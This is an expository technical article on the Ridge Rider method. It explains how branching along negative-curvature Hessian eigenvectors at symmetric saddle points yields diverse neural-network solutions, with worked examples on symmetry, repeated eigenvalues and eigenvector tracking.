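# Finding different solutions by branching along negative-curvature directions at symmetric saddle points

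## Why start several searches at a saddle point instead of using new random seeds?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, to reduce a single number called the loss. In image classification, the loss measures how badly the network's outputs match the correct labels. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting reward, the loss is minus the expected return, the total reward the agent can expect. Many parameter settings reach about the same loss but can behave quite differently in situations the loss does not cover. Branching along negative-curvature directions finds several of these settings systematically. The search starts at a saddle point, a point of zero slope from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, and sends a separate copy of the network down each falling direction. *Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder,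 Metz and colleagues, NeurIPS 2020) proposed the method.

The usual way to find a second solution is to train again with a new random seed, the number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Whether starting from a saddle point is worthwhile depends partly on how much the solutions from different seeds vary.

### What repeated training returns

In some tasks, new random seeds produce almost no variety in the solutions. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021), each training image was a collage of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object or animal. Any one of the four was enough to predict the label. When only one picture was informative, the same small network could learn from it, most easily from the digit and least easily from the photograph, so solutions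 that ignore the digit exist. Ordinary training never found them, even in batches of 32 networks, repeated five times, and with every common regulariser the team tried. All the networks relied on the digit alone and scored no better than chance when it was uninformative.

Researchers call this preference for the simplest predictive pattern the simplicity bias. Changing the seed does little to reduce it, because it comes largely from things that all the runs share. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces part of it to the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. A different activation function could steer a network towards a different part of a similar collage.

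In other settings, the seed matters a good deal. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. Only the seed differed, and the final losses were within 5% of one another. They then trained each network further to compute the angle between two lines that join cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the test mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Three networks reached 0.40, another twelve reached 0.30, and 216 showed no real generalisation.

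At that rate, one would have to train about 93 networks on average to get one in the top group. Loss is a poor way to identify these networks. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, two were among the best fifteen, about as many as a random draw would give. The initial parameters did not explain which runs did well either. When Yang and Park combined the initial parameters of ten runs with one another's data orders, a run's original score did not predict how well its parameters would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other parameters.

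*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports image classifiers that differ only in their random seed but perform substantially differently on corrupted images. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small disturbances early in training reliably send otherwise identical runs to different minima. Different minima can still be the same kind of solution, though. The networks trained on collages all read the digit, even though they ended with different parameters.

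A cruder option is to vary the overall size of the initial parameters. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, using an image classifier and a deliberately slow training recipe. Every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training data, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest initial size to 58.6% at the largest. A well-tuned recipe reached 94.2% and removed the dependence on initial size. Good training practice can therefore remove a source of variety that a search might have used.

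Parker-Holder and colleagues write that running gradient descent many times would typically produce the same type of solution. The collages fit this claim, but it is too strong as a general rule. Across these experiments, a new seed gives no control over which solution a run finds, and finding a rare one may take a very large number of runs.

### Slope, curvature and saddle points

A small example from Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, contains all the concepts the method needs. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and the loss is

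L(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y².

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, which here is (x, y³ − y). Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, and the step size α sets how far. Stochastic gradient descent, the version in general use, estimates the gradient from a random batch of data at each step.

The gradient is zero at three points, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so distinguishing them requires the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives. In this example its diagonal entries are 1 and 3y² − 1, and the others are zero. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in which the matrix only rescales a step, and the scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, is the curvature in that direction.

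At (0, 1) and (0, −1), the eigenvalues are 1 and 2. Both are positive, so the loss rises in every direction and these points are minima. At the origin, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the loss rises along x and falls both ways along y. This makes the origin a saddle point, and a strict one because at least one eigenvalue is negative. The saddle results from a symmetry in the loss, which stays the same when y is replaced with −y. The origin lies midway between two equally good minima.

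Each minimum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches it. With small steps, a start with positive y leads to (0, 1) and a start with negative y to (0, −1). Only a start exactly on the line y = 0 leads to the saddle. Lee and colleagues proved that, in general, a random start has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle if the step size is small enough for the curvature of the loss.

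The theorem does not limit how long the escape takes. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that escape can take exponential time, and that small random perturbations reduce this to polynomial time. Neither result concerns the direction in which the parameters leave the saddle point.

### Why nearby starts leave in the same direction

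Starting gradient descent many times close to one saddle mostly fails to produce runs that leave it in different directions. A short calculation, which Parker-Holder and colleagues include as a well-known fact, shows why.

Measure the parameters from the saddle, and write the displacement at step t as a sum of components along the eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, with sizes a₁(t), a₂(t) and so on. Close to the saddle the gradient is approximately the Hessian times the displacement. The Hessian multiplies the component along eᵢ by its eigenvalue λᵢ, so the gradient has the component λᵢaᵢ(t) in that direction. Gradient descent subtracts α times this amount:

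aᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ(t) − αλᵢaᵢ(t) = (1 − αλᵢ) aᵢ(t).

After T steps, the component is its initial size multiplied by (1 − αλᵢ) to the power T. If the eigenvalue λᵢ is positive and the step size α is small, 1 − αλᵢ is less than 1 and the component shrinks toward zero. A negative eigenvalue makes 1 − αλᵢ greater than 1, so the component grows exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

Suppose two falling directions have eigenvalues −1 and −0.5, the step size is 0.1, and both components start at 0.000001. Each step multiplies the first component by 1.1 and the second by 1.05. After 100 steps the first has grown about 13,800-fold, to 0.0138, and the second 131-fold, to 0.00013. The first is then 105 times the second, so the parameters are moving away from the saddle in a direction within about half a degree of the first eigenvector.

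Random starts barely change this. The second component is larger after 100 steps only if it starts more than 105 times as large as the first. If the starting direction is uniformly random in the plane of the two eigenvectors, that happens in about 0.6% of runs. The other runs leave along the first eigenvector, in one direction or the other, so hundreds of restarts mostly lead to the same two exits. Small random disturbances during the run shorten the time spent near the saddle but don't change the growth factors.

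Starting closer to the saddle makes this worse, because the fastest direction has more time to outgrow the others. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves a version of this for two-layer linear networks whose parameters start near zero, at a typical size ε. In these networks, the growth rates are the strengths s₁, s₂ and so on of the separate patterns linking inputs to outputs. When the strongest pattern reaches a size of about 1, the others are at most about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For example, if the second pattern is half as strong as the first and ε is one millionth, the others are at most about one thousandth.

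Such a network does learn the second pattern later. It reaches another saddle, where it learns the strongest remaining pattern, so the solution grows more complex in stages. This suggests that the order of escape should affect the final result when the first pattern already brings the loss close to its minimum and leaves little to gain from the others. The digit in the collages looks like such a case, although nobody derived that experiment from curvature.

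Parker-Holder and colleagues also illustrate the effect on a two-dimensional surface, where gradient descent from near the centre finds only the two local minima on the steep sides, while paths along the less curved direction lead to the global minima. A second picture, from a small decision problem, shows two gradient descent runs following exactly the same path. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because deterministic runs from the same point must coincide.

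The calculation applies only if the negative eigenvalues are unequal. If two descent directions have the same curvature, movement along both grows at the same rate, and symmetry tends to produce such ties. The saddle must also be strict, meaning that it has at least one negative eigenvalue. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that in the deep networks it studies, the point where all parameters are zero may have none.

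### Separate copies and a later choice

Ridge Rider places several copies of the parameters at the saddle and moves each along a different eigenvector of the Hessian with a negative eigenvalue, whether or not it is the steepest way down. When a copy can no longer reduce the loss along its path, the procedure branches again from there. A route can then be described by a list of numbers. For example, "3, 1" means the third eigenvector at the first branching point and the first at the second. This turns the search through a continuous space into a search over discrete choices. If each branching point has three negative eigenvectors and each is followed in both directions, there are six routes after the first branching and 36 after the second. An earlier method, Eigen Vector Descent (2012), also stepped along eigenvectors of the Hessian, but it kept a single network and took the best step each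 time, so it didn't produce a set of alternatives.

A set of different solutions is useful because some qualities, such as generalisation, are hard to optimise directly. Parker-Holder and colleagues argue against putting generalisation into the loss by citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A validation set, which is data held back from training, gives a reliable estimate of the error on new data only if it isn't used for training. Once gradient descent minimises the validation error, the validation set is just more training data. The researchers see coordination with strangers as a similar problem, because by definition an agent can't practise with its eventual partner. They therefore propose to generate a finite set of solutions from the training data first, and to use the validation data only to choose among them.

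Standard statistics supports the second step. If K solutions are fixed in advance and tested on m validation examples, then with 95% probability every measured error rate is within √(ln(40K)/(2m)) of the true one. With 10,000 examples, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for one solution, 2.0 for a hundred and 3.0 for a million. Choosing among many candidates reduces precision only slightly, because the margin depends on K only through its logarithm. The guarantee does not apply to gradient descent on the validation error, which chooses from a continuum of solutions.

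The guarantee covers only new data that resemble the validation data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks that differed only in their seed on certified robustness, a proof that small changes to an input leave a network's answer unchanged. Scores on two test sets of handwritten digits correlated at 96.6% or more. For Mars Frost, another image dataset, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so the best seed on one test set could easily be mediocre on the other. Teney and colleagues likewise leave the choice to a separate stage, and insist that it needs information from outside the training distribution. An ordinary validation set of collages cannot distinguish a network that relies on digits from one that relies on clothing, since both predict the labels.

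The bound also doesn't depend on how the K solutions were found. A hundred networks trained from different random seeds get the same guarantee as a hundred found by branching from a saddle, so the extra work of computing curvature is worthwhile only if the branches contain useful solutions that the seeds would have missed.

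## How does symmetry create saddle points and repeated curvature?

The saddle in the two-parameter example lay at the origin because replacing y with −y left the loss unchanged. Symmetries also create saddle points in larger models, and they make some of the downhill directions at a saddle equally steep.

A symmetry of the loss L is a transformation g of the full parameter vector θ that leaves the loss unchanged, so L(gθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Most of the symmetries below are permutations, which exchange parameters with one another, or sign flips. Both are linear and preserve distances.

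### Symmetries of the network and of the task

Some symmetries come from the network's design and hold for any data and any task. For example, exchanging two hidden units (units between the input and output), along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in parameter space but the same output for every input. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) uses this exchange as its basic example.

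Other symmetries come from the task. In a card game whose rules treat all colours alike, we can swap the weights that read red cards with those that read blue cards, and the weights that choose red actions with those that choose blue ones. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that the swap must cover the input and output layers of all the players at once. The team then scores the same but plays differently. For example, a player who used red cards as a signal now uses blue ones.

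Task symmetries depend on the data as well as the network. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) gives an example with two clouds of data points centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Swapping the two coordinates of every point leaves the clouds unchanged. Swapping the first-layer weights that multiply those coordinates therefore leaves the average loss unchanged, though it can change the network's output for an individual point. The symmetry is only approximate for a finite sample, because the sampled clouds are not perfectly balanced.

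When searching for different behaviour, breaking a task symmetry is much more useful than breaking a symmetry among hidden units, which only determines which unit does which job. Breaking a task symmetry produces a different strategy, though one that is no better or worse than its mirror images.

### Why balanced points have no slope in most directions

Take a loss with three interchangeable parameters:

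L(a, b, c) = ¼(a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴) − ½(a² + b² + c²) + 0.2(ab + ac + bc).

Permuting a, b and c leaves the function unchanged, and the points fixed by every permutation are those with a = b = c. The slope along a is a³ − a + 0.2(b + c), and the other two slopes have the same form. At a point (t, t, t), all three slopes equal t³ − 0.6t, so the gradient points along the line a = b = c. The stationary points on this line are therefore where t³ − 0.6t = 0, which gives t = 0 and t ≈ ±0.775.

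Differentiating L(gθ) = L(θ) for any distance-preserving linear symmetry g gives ∇L(gθ) = g∇L(θ). If g leaves θ fixed, this becomes ∇L(θ) = g∇L(θ), so g leaves the gradient fixed too. The gradient therefore lies within the set of points that g fixes, so if the loss has no slope at θ within that set, it has no slope at θ in any direction.

This is a simple case of Palais's principle of symmetric criticality. *Symmetric critical knots for O'Hara's energies* (2017) gives the version for finite groups of symmetries, which covers permutations. *On ideal lemniscates, butterflies, and circular waves* (2026) proves a finite version by averaging. At a symmetric point, the slope along any direction v equals the slope along each of its images under the symmetries, so it also equals the slope along their average. That average is a symmetric direction, where the slope is zero by assumption, so the slope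 along v is zero too.

The principle can fail for other groups, and *Symmetric Criticality in Classical Field Theory* (2010) gives the exact condition for it to hold for every invariant function. One counterexample is the loss L(x, y) = y with the shears that move (x, y) to (x + sy, y) for any number s. The shears leave the loss unchanged, and the points they all fix form the line y = 0. The loss is constant on that line, but its slope in the y direction is 1 everywhere.

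### When a symmetric point is a saddle

Symmetry guarantees a stationary point but does not determine its type. In the three-parameter example, the Hessian has 3a² − 1, 3b² − 1 and 3c² − 1 on its diagonal and 0.2 everywhere else. At the origin all its eigenvalues are negative, so the origin is a local maximum. Adding a fourth parameter w with the term ½w² would make it a saddle. At the two points where a = b = c ≈ ±0.775, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2, so both points are local minima. Their loss is −0.27, much higher than the loss of about −0.98 at the best minima, which lie at unbalanced points such as (1.01, 1.01, −1.16). A search that started from either balanced minimum would have no negative-curvature direction to follow.

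Critical points that keep only some of a function's symmetries can also differ in type, and may be saddles or minima. Arjevani uses the function x⁴ + x²y² + y⁴ − 2x² − 2y², which is unchanged when x and y are swapped or when either changes sign. The origin is fixed by all these symmetries and is a maximum. The point (1, 0) is fixed when y changes sign and is a saddle with curvatures 8 and −2. The point (0.82, 0.82) is fixed when x and y are swapped and is a minimum.

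Neural networks have symmetric minima too. *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) analyses local minima that are worse than the best solution and whose weight matrices stay the same when their rows and columns are permuted together. If the loss is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum, so symmetry creates no saddles. The Hessian at a symmetric saddle can be entirely zero.

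### Why mirror-image directions have the same curvature

Differentiating L(gθ) = L(θ) a second time gives gᵀH(gθ)g = H(θ), where H is the Hessian and gᵀ the transpose of g. For a distance-preserving symmetry, gᵀ is the inverse of g. At a point that g leaves fixed, the equation therefore becomes

Hg = gH.

The Hessian H and the symmetry g commute, meaning that Hg = gH. If v is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, then H(gv) = g(Hv) = λ(gv), so gv is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If gv points along a different line from v, the eigenvalue occurs at least twice. This holds even if the point is not stationary.

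At the origin of the three-parameter example, the Hessian is

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **b** | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| **c** | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 |

Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1, 0), which raises a and lowers b, gives (−1.2, 1.2, 0), so this direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1.2. By symmetry, (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) have the same eigenvalue. All three directions lie in the plane where the changes to a, b and c add up to zero, so the eigenvalue −1.2 occurs twice and every direction in that plane is an eigenvector. The direction (1, 1, 1), which changes all three parameters equally, has the remaining eigenvalue, −1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.6.

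If the Hessian for N interchangeable parameters has p on the diagonal and q elsewhere, its eigenvalues are p − q, which occurs N − 1 times, and p + (N − 1)q, which occurs once. *Symmetry & Critical Points* (2024) also states that there are at most two distinct eigenvalues for any number of interchangeable coordinates. When q is positive, as here, p − q is the lower eigenvalue. Raising two parameters together then adds more to the loss than raising them separately, and the steepest way down makes the parameters unequal. When q is negative, p + (N − 1)q is lower, and the steepest way down keeps the parameters equal.

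Whether curvatures repeat depends on how the parameters are scaled. Suppose we write c = 2d and train d instead of c. The model can represent the same functions, but the eigenvalues at the origin now all differ, at about −4.10, −1.2 and −0.70. Exchanging the parameters now stretches some distances, so gᵀ is no longer the inverse of g. Arjevani calls this splitting of the eigenvalues "spectral refraction". A method that uses repeated curvature to detect symmetry therefore relies on equivalent parts of the model having equal scales.

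It also relies on a correct Hessian, which is hard to get for networks with ReLU units, whose output max(0, z) has a kink at zero. Arjevani gives the example of averaging max(0, x − w) over normally distributed x, where the true second derivative of the average with respect to w is about 0.40 at w = 0. Automatic differentiation, the usual software method for computing derivatives, returns zero because it differentiates one example at a time and omits the kink's contribution.

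### Directions that keep the symmetry and directions that break it

Moving along (1, 1, 1) keeps a, b and c equal, so every permutation still leaves the new point fixed, while moving along a direction in the zero-sum plane makes at least two of them unequal and breaks the symmetry. In general, one can choose the Hessian's eigenvectors so that each either keeps all the symmetries or is at right angles to every direction that does. If every symmetry g leaves v unchanged, then g(Hv) = H(gv) = Hv, so Hv is also unchanged and the Hessian maps each of these two sets of directions to itself. *Bifurcation analysis in a frustrated nematic cell* (2013), a study of liquid crystals, proves this alongside the principle of symmetric criticality.

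The starting direction affects where a path can end. From the origin, the loss along (1, 1, 1) falls towards the balanced minimum at (0.775, 0.775, 0.775), where the loss is −0.27. A path that starts along (1, 1, −2) can reach the much better minimum near (1.01, 1.01, −1.16).

A path may also break only part of the symmetry. The direction (1, 1, −2) keeps a and b equal, so exchanging them leaves each point on the path unchanged. Moving along (1, −1, 0) instead leads to a stationary point near (1.10, −1.10, 0), where the loss is −0.72 and still has negative curvature along c. Branching again there would create one path with c positive and another with c negative.

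Repeated eigenvalues are an imperfect sign of symmetry breaking. With only two interchangeable parameters, the direction (1, −1) breaks the symmetry, but its eigenvalue need not repeat, because exchanging the parameters only reverses the direction. Conversely, eigenvalues can repeat at points without any symmetry. The sum of all pairwise products of the parameters (ab + ac + bc for three parameters) has the same Hessian everywhere, so its eigenvalue −1 repeats even where all the parameters differ. Arjevani also finds repeated eigenvalues in trained three-layer networks whose weights change under any exchange or rescaling of hidden units.

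### How many different curvatures remain?

In practice the interchangeable parts are usually sets of parameters, such as all the weights that belong to one card colour. Suppose a model has n parameters in total, including N interchangeable sets of m parameters each. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that, at a point that all exchanges of these sets leave fixed, the Hessian has at most

n − m(N − 2)

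distinct eigenvalues. The proof comes down to counting the two types of direction.

A direction that keeps the symmetry must change every set in the same way. The changes to one set therefore determine the changes to all the others, leaving m free choices for the sets and n − mN for the remaining parameters. This gives n − m(N − 1) independent directions, with at most that many distinct eigenvalues.

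The other m(N − 1) directions break the symmetry. If exchanging two sets changes an eigenvector v, subtracting the exchanged version from v gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue that changes only those two sets, by opposite amounts. Keeping one of the two sets fixed and exchanging the other with each remaining set in turn gives a total of N − 1 independent eigenvectors with that eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue of this type therefore accounts for at least N − 1 of the m(N − 1) directions, so there are at most m such eigenvalues. Adding m to n − m(N − 1) gives the bound.

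In the three-parameter example, n = 3, m = 1 and N = 3, so the bound is 2, and the Hessian has two distinct eigenvalues. With two interchangeable sets, the bound is n, so it doesn't guarantee any repeated eigenvalues.

How much this shortens a search depends on the model. For a card-playing network with five colours, 1,000 parameters for each colour and 2,000 shared ones, the Hessian could still have 4,000 distinct eigenvalues out of 7,000. Symmetry among hidden units reduces the number far more. An image classifier with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and ten outputs has 101,770 parameters, including 795 for each hidden unit. At a point where all the hidden units are identical, its Hessian has at most 1,600 distinct eigenvalues.

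The Hessian's eigenvalues repeat exactly only at an exactly symmetric point. Parker-Holder and colleagues start from small random parameters for image classification, which gives groups of nearly equal eigenvalues. They show that an eigenvalue changes by at most β times the distance moved, where β limits how fast the Hessian changes. Starting closer to the symmetric point therefore gives tighter groups.

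### The maximally invariant saddle

Ridge Rider starts at the maximally invariant saddle, which Parker-Holder and colleagues define as the point with the smallest gradient among those that every symmetry leaves fixed. This starting point does not favour any of the equivalent solutions, and equivalent directions have equal curvature there.

The definition's use of "every symmetry" makes sense if one considers only permutations, as the proofs in the paper's appendix do. As written, the definition covers any one-to-one rearrangement that preserves the loss, which would include swapping two arbitrary points of equal loss. It would also include adding a constant to all the final scores, which leaves the outputs of many classifiers unchanged but moves every point.

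Even then, the point may not be a saddle. The three-parameter example has three balanced points with zero gradient, of which one is a maximum and two are minima. The definition does not distinguish between them, so negative curvature requires a separate check.

For reinforcement learning, Parker-Holder and colleagues give a recipe that does not require knowing the symmetries. It applies to a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for each action in each state. The recipe is to minimise

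|∇J(θ)| − λH(π),

where J is the expected return, H(π) here stands for the entropy of the policy, and λ is a positive weight. Entropy measures how random the choices are and is highest when all actions are equally likely. Rewarding it discourages the policy from favouring one of several equivalent actions.

According to the appendix, the policy with the highest total entropy among those with the same gradient size is unchanged by every symmetry. This assumes that the agent never visits a state twice in an episode, and that the policy uses the softmax function, which turns the parameters into positive probabilities. As stated, the result fails when policies tie for the highest entropy. Suppose an episode starts in one of two equally likely states, and in each state one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Exchanging the states is a symmetry. One policy picks the rewarded action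 with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other, and a second policy picks it with probability 0.9 in both. The two policies have the same gradient size, and both have the highest entropy possible for that size, but exchanging the states changes the first policy.

In this example, the recipe can return the uneven policy when λ is about 0.18. A large enough weight on entropy avoids this problem, because when λ is 0.25 or above the recipe always returns the policy that chooses every action equally often, which no permutation changes. For their decision-tree experiments, Parker-Holder and colleagues found the starting point simply by maximising entropy.

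However, the equal-probability policy is often not a stationary point. According to the appendix, the gradient for an action in a single decision is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If two equally likely actions have rewards of 10 and −1, the average is 4.5 and the gradient is (2.75, −2.75). Softmax probabilities are never zero, so the gradient is zero only if both actions have the same reward. If the rewards differ, the problem has no saddle and the search starts where the gradient is nonzero. Coordination games are a better match. When two players must pick the same one of several equally valuable levers, every lever is equally good against a partner who chooses at random, so the equal-probability policy is a saddle.

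### Continuous symmetries produce flat directions

Permutations jump from one point to another, but other symmetries move the parameters gradually and generally produce zero eigenvalues. Take a model that multiplies its input by u and then by v, with the loss ½(uv − 1)². Doubling u and halving v leaves the loss unchanged, as does any smaller rescaling of this kind. At the minimum (1, 1), the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (1, −1), along which a small rescaling moves the parameters.

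*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) derives the general rule by differentiating the symmetry condition. The Hessian times the direction in which the symmetry moves the parameters equals a term proportional to the gradient. The gradient is zero at a stationary point, so the curvature along this direction is also zero there. Elsewhere, the curvature along it can be positive or negative.

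The rule doesn't apply at points that the continuous symmetry leaves fixed, such as the origin in the example above. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle without a flat direction. The flat direction appears only after the parameters leave the saddle.

Trained networks have many flat or nearly flat directions. Kühn and Rosenow count 400 zero eigenvalues out of 460 in a two-layer linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs. With ReLU units, only the 20 that come from rescaling stay exactly zero, and most of the others become small but positive. Exact symmetries do not explain every flat direction. Arjevani studies a family of minima in a three-layer ReLU network with d inputs and d units in each hidden layer. These minima have at least d(d + 2) zero eigenvalues, and rescaling accounts for only 2d of them.

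Moving along a flat direction that comes from rescaling changes the network's parameters but not its outputs. A search for different behaviour along flat directions therefore has to use those that do not come from such symmetries.

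## How does Ridge Rider follow and branch among curvature directions?

Ridge Rider takes its first directions from the eigenvectors at the starting point and updates each direction after every step. The updates are needed because the Hessian changes as the parameters move, so a direction of negative curvature at the saddle may not be one a short distance away. Parker-Holder and colleagues give an exact version of the algorithm for small problems and an approximate one for neural networks, and support each with a theorem.

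### The exact algorithm

The exact version computes the full Hessian and all its eigenvectors at each step.

1. Find the starting point.
2. List the eigenvectors of the Hessian that have negative eigenvalues, or only the few with the most negative ones.
3. Make two copies of the parameters for each eigenvector, one for each direction along it, and store them in a list called the archive.
4. Take one copy from the archive and move it a distance α along its eigenvector.
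5. Recompute the Hessian and continue with the new eigenvector that has the greatest overlap with the old one.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until a stopping rule ends the ride.
7. List the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues at the new point, add copies for them to the archive, and return to step 4.

A route ends where no negative eigenvalue remains, and ordinary gradient descent can then finish the optimization. The starting point may also be a local maximum, since the researchers call any stationary point with at least one direction of negative curvature a saddle, as they explain in their published reply to the NeurIPS reviewers.

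The overlap in step 5 is the inner product of two unit eigenvectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the program may have to flip the new one to keep the copy from reversing direction. Each step has length α regardless of the slope, whereas a gradient descent step shrinks with the slope and has length zero at the saddle.

The order of the search depends on which entry the program takes from the archive next. If it always takes the oldest entry, it completes every ride from the first branching point before any from the second, which is breadth-first search. If it always takes the newest, it follows one route to the end before returning to the others, which is depth-first search. It can also choose at random or take the entry with the lowest loss.

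The stopping rule is a heuristic, such as ending a ride when the curvature turns positive or the loss stops falling. In their decision-tree experiments, Parker-Holder and colleagues stopped when the policy no longer improved or when the overlap fell below 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. They adapted the step length by starting with a long trial step and halving it until the overlap reached 0.95.

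In *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues (2021) describe Ridge Rider as one case of a general tree search with five parts: a starting point, a choice of directions, a way to continue along each branch, a rule for branching again and a way to rank the results. They call choosing among several stationary points an open problem and suggest preferring the one whose negative eigenvalues have the largest total magnitude.

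### A ride in two variables

Take the loss

L(x, y) = −x² − ½y² + ¼(x⁴ + y⁴).

Its slopes along x and y are x³ − 2x and y³ − y. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 3x² − 2 and 3y² − 1, so the eigenvectors always lie along the axes. At the origin, the curvatures are −2 along x and −1 along y.

Suppose a copy rides along y in steps of 0.1 and stops when the curvature in that direction turns positive. The curvature changes sign at y ≈ 0.58, so the ride ends after six steps, at y = 0.6. Gradient descent then leads to (0, 1), which is another saddle because the curvature along x is still −2. A second ride, along x, ends at x = 0.9, and gradient descent leads from there to a minimum at (1.41, 1).

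| Stage | Point | Curvature along x | Curvature along y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| End of the ride along y | (0, 0.6) | −2 | 0.08 | −0.15 |
| After gradient descent | (0, 1) | −2 | 2 | −0.25 |
| End of the ride along x | (0.9, 1) | 0.43 | 2 | −0.90 |
| After gradient descent | (1.41, 1) | 4 | 2 | −1.25 |

Riding the other way along x leads to (−1.41, 1), which has the same loss.

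Gradient descent stops at (0, 1) only if x is exactly zero. With a step size of 0.1, a rounding error of one millionth in x grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and reaches about 1 after some 75 steps. The copy then slides into only one of the two minima, without branching. The published pseudocode avoids this by branching as soon as the ride stops, at (0, 0.6), and reaches the same two minima.

The fingerprint of this route is "2, 1" because y has the second most negative eigenvalue at the origin and x has the most negative one at (0, 1). A route that starts along x passes through (1.41, 0) or (−1.41, 0), where the loss is −1, and then turns along y. Its fingerprint is "1, 1", and it ends at one of the same four minima, (±1.41, ±1). The full search makes four first rides and eight second rides, and finds each minimum twice.

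A fingerprint therefore labels a route, and different routes can lead to the same solution. The fingerprint also omits which direction the route takes along each eigenvector, so "2, 1" covers all four minima here. Parker-Holder and colleagues claim too much when they write that the fingerprint identifies a solution uniquely except where eigenvalues repeat. Their algorithm for coordination games handles the missing direction by keeping the best-scoring solution for each fingerprint.

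Eigen Vector Descent, the earlier single-network method, has no archive and would return only one of these minima. Satoh and Nakano (2012), in *Eigen Vector Descent and Line Search for Multilayer Perceptron*, designed it for narrow valleys of the loss, where ordinary methods stall. In each cycle, it estimates a good step length along every eigenvector. One variant takes the best of these steps, another adds them all, and a third picks the better of those two results. On an artificial problem with a known answer, every variant recovered the correct weights in all 100 runs, while gradient descent and a quasi-Newton method never did. This supports moving along eigenvectors, but the aim was for every run to reach the same answer.

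### When two curvatures cross

The overlap rule matters most when the order of the eigenvalues changes during a ride. On a ride along x from the origin, the curvature along x starts at −2 and rises past the y direction's curvature of −1 at x ≈ 0.577. A program that always followed the most negative eigenvalue would make a right-angled turn there, but the overlap rule keeps the ride on the x-axis.

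Parker-Holder and colleagues justify following an eigenvector as it changes by saying that eigenvectors are continuous functions of the Hessian. This is true as long as the eigenvalue stays separate from its neighbours. In *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*, Greenbaum, Li and Overton (2019) bound how fast an eigenvector can turn. For a symmetric matrix such as the Hessian, this rate is at most the matrix's rate of change divided by the eigengap, the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue. The bound grows without limit as the gap closes.

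How eigenvectors behave where eigenvalues cross depends on the loss. Parusiński and Rainer (2023), in *Perturbation theory of polynomials and linear operators*, review Franz Rellich's 1937 results. If a symmetric matrix depends on one parameter through convergent power series, its eigenvectors can pass smoothly through a crossing. This guarantee fails with two or more parameters, and for some matrices that vary smoothly but have no such series. In Rellich's example of the latter, the eigenvectors rotate faster and faster as the two eigenvalues meet, and have no limiting direction.

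Curvatures that nearly cross can cause as much trouble as curvatures that do. If we add 0.01xy to the two-variable loss, the curvatures on the x-axis now come within 0.02 of each other near x = 0.577 and then separate, and their eigenvectors exchange directions over a short distance. A ride with steps of 0.1 jumps over this stretch. The best-matching eigenvector on the far side is within 10 degrees of the old direction, so the ride continues to about (0.9, 0), where a second branching leads to minima with y positive and y negative.

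With steps of 0.001, the eigenvector turns by at most about 5 degrees per step, and the overlap rule follows it through the turn. The ride leaves the x-axis and ends near (0.82, −0.58), where both curvatures are about to become positive, and gradient descent then leads to the minimum near (1.41, −1). This branch never reaches the minimum near (1.41, 1), although rides that start along y still do. The branch finds fewer minima when it tracks the eigenvector more accurately, so the step length partly determines which solutions a fingerprint covers.

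### The approximate version

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so the approximate version of Ridge Rider uses Hessian-vector products, which automatic differentiation can compute without forming the Hessian.

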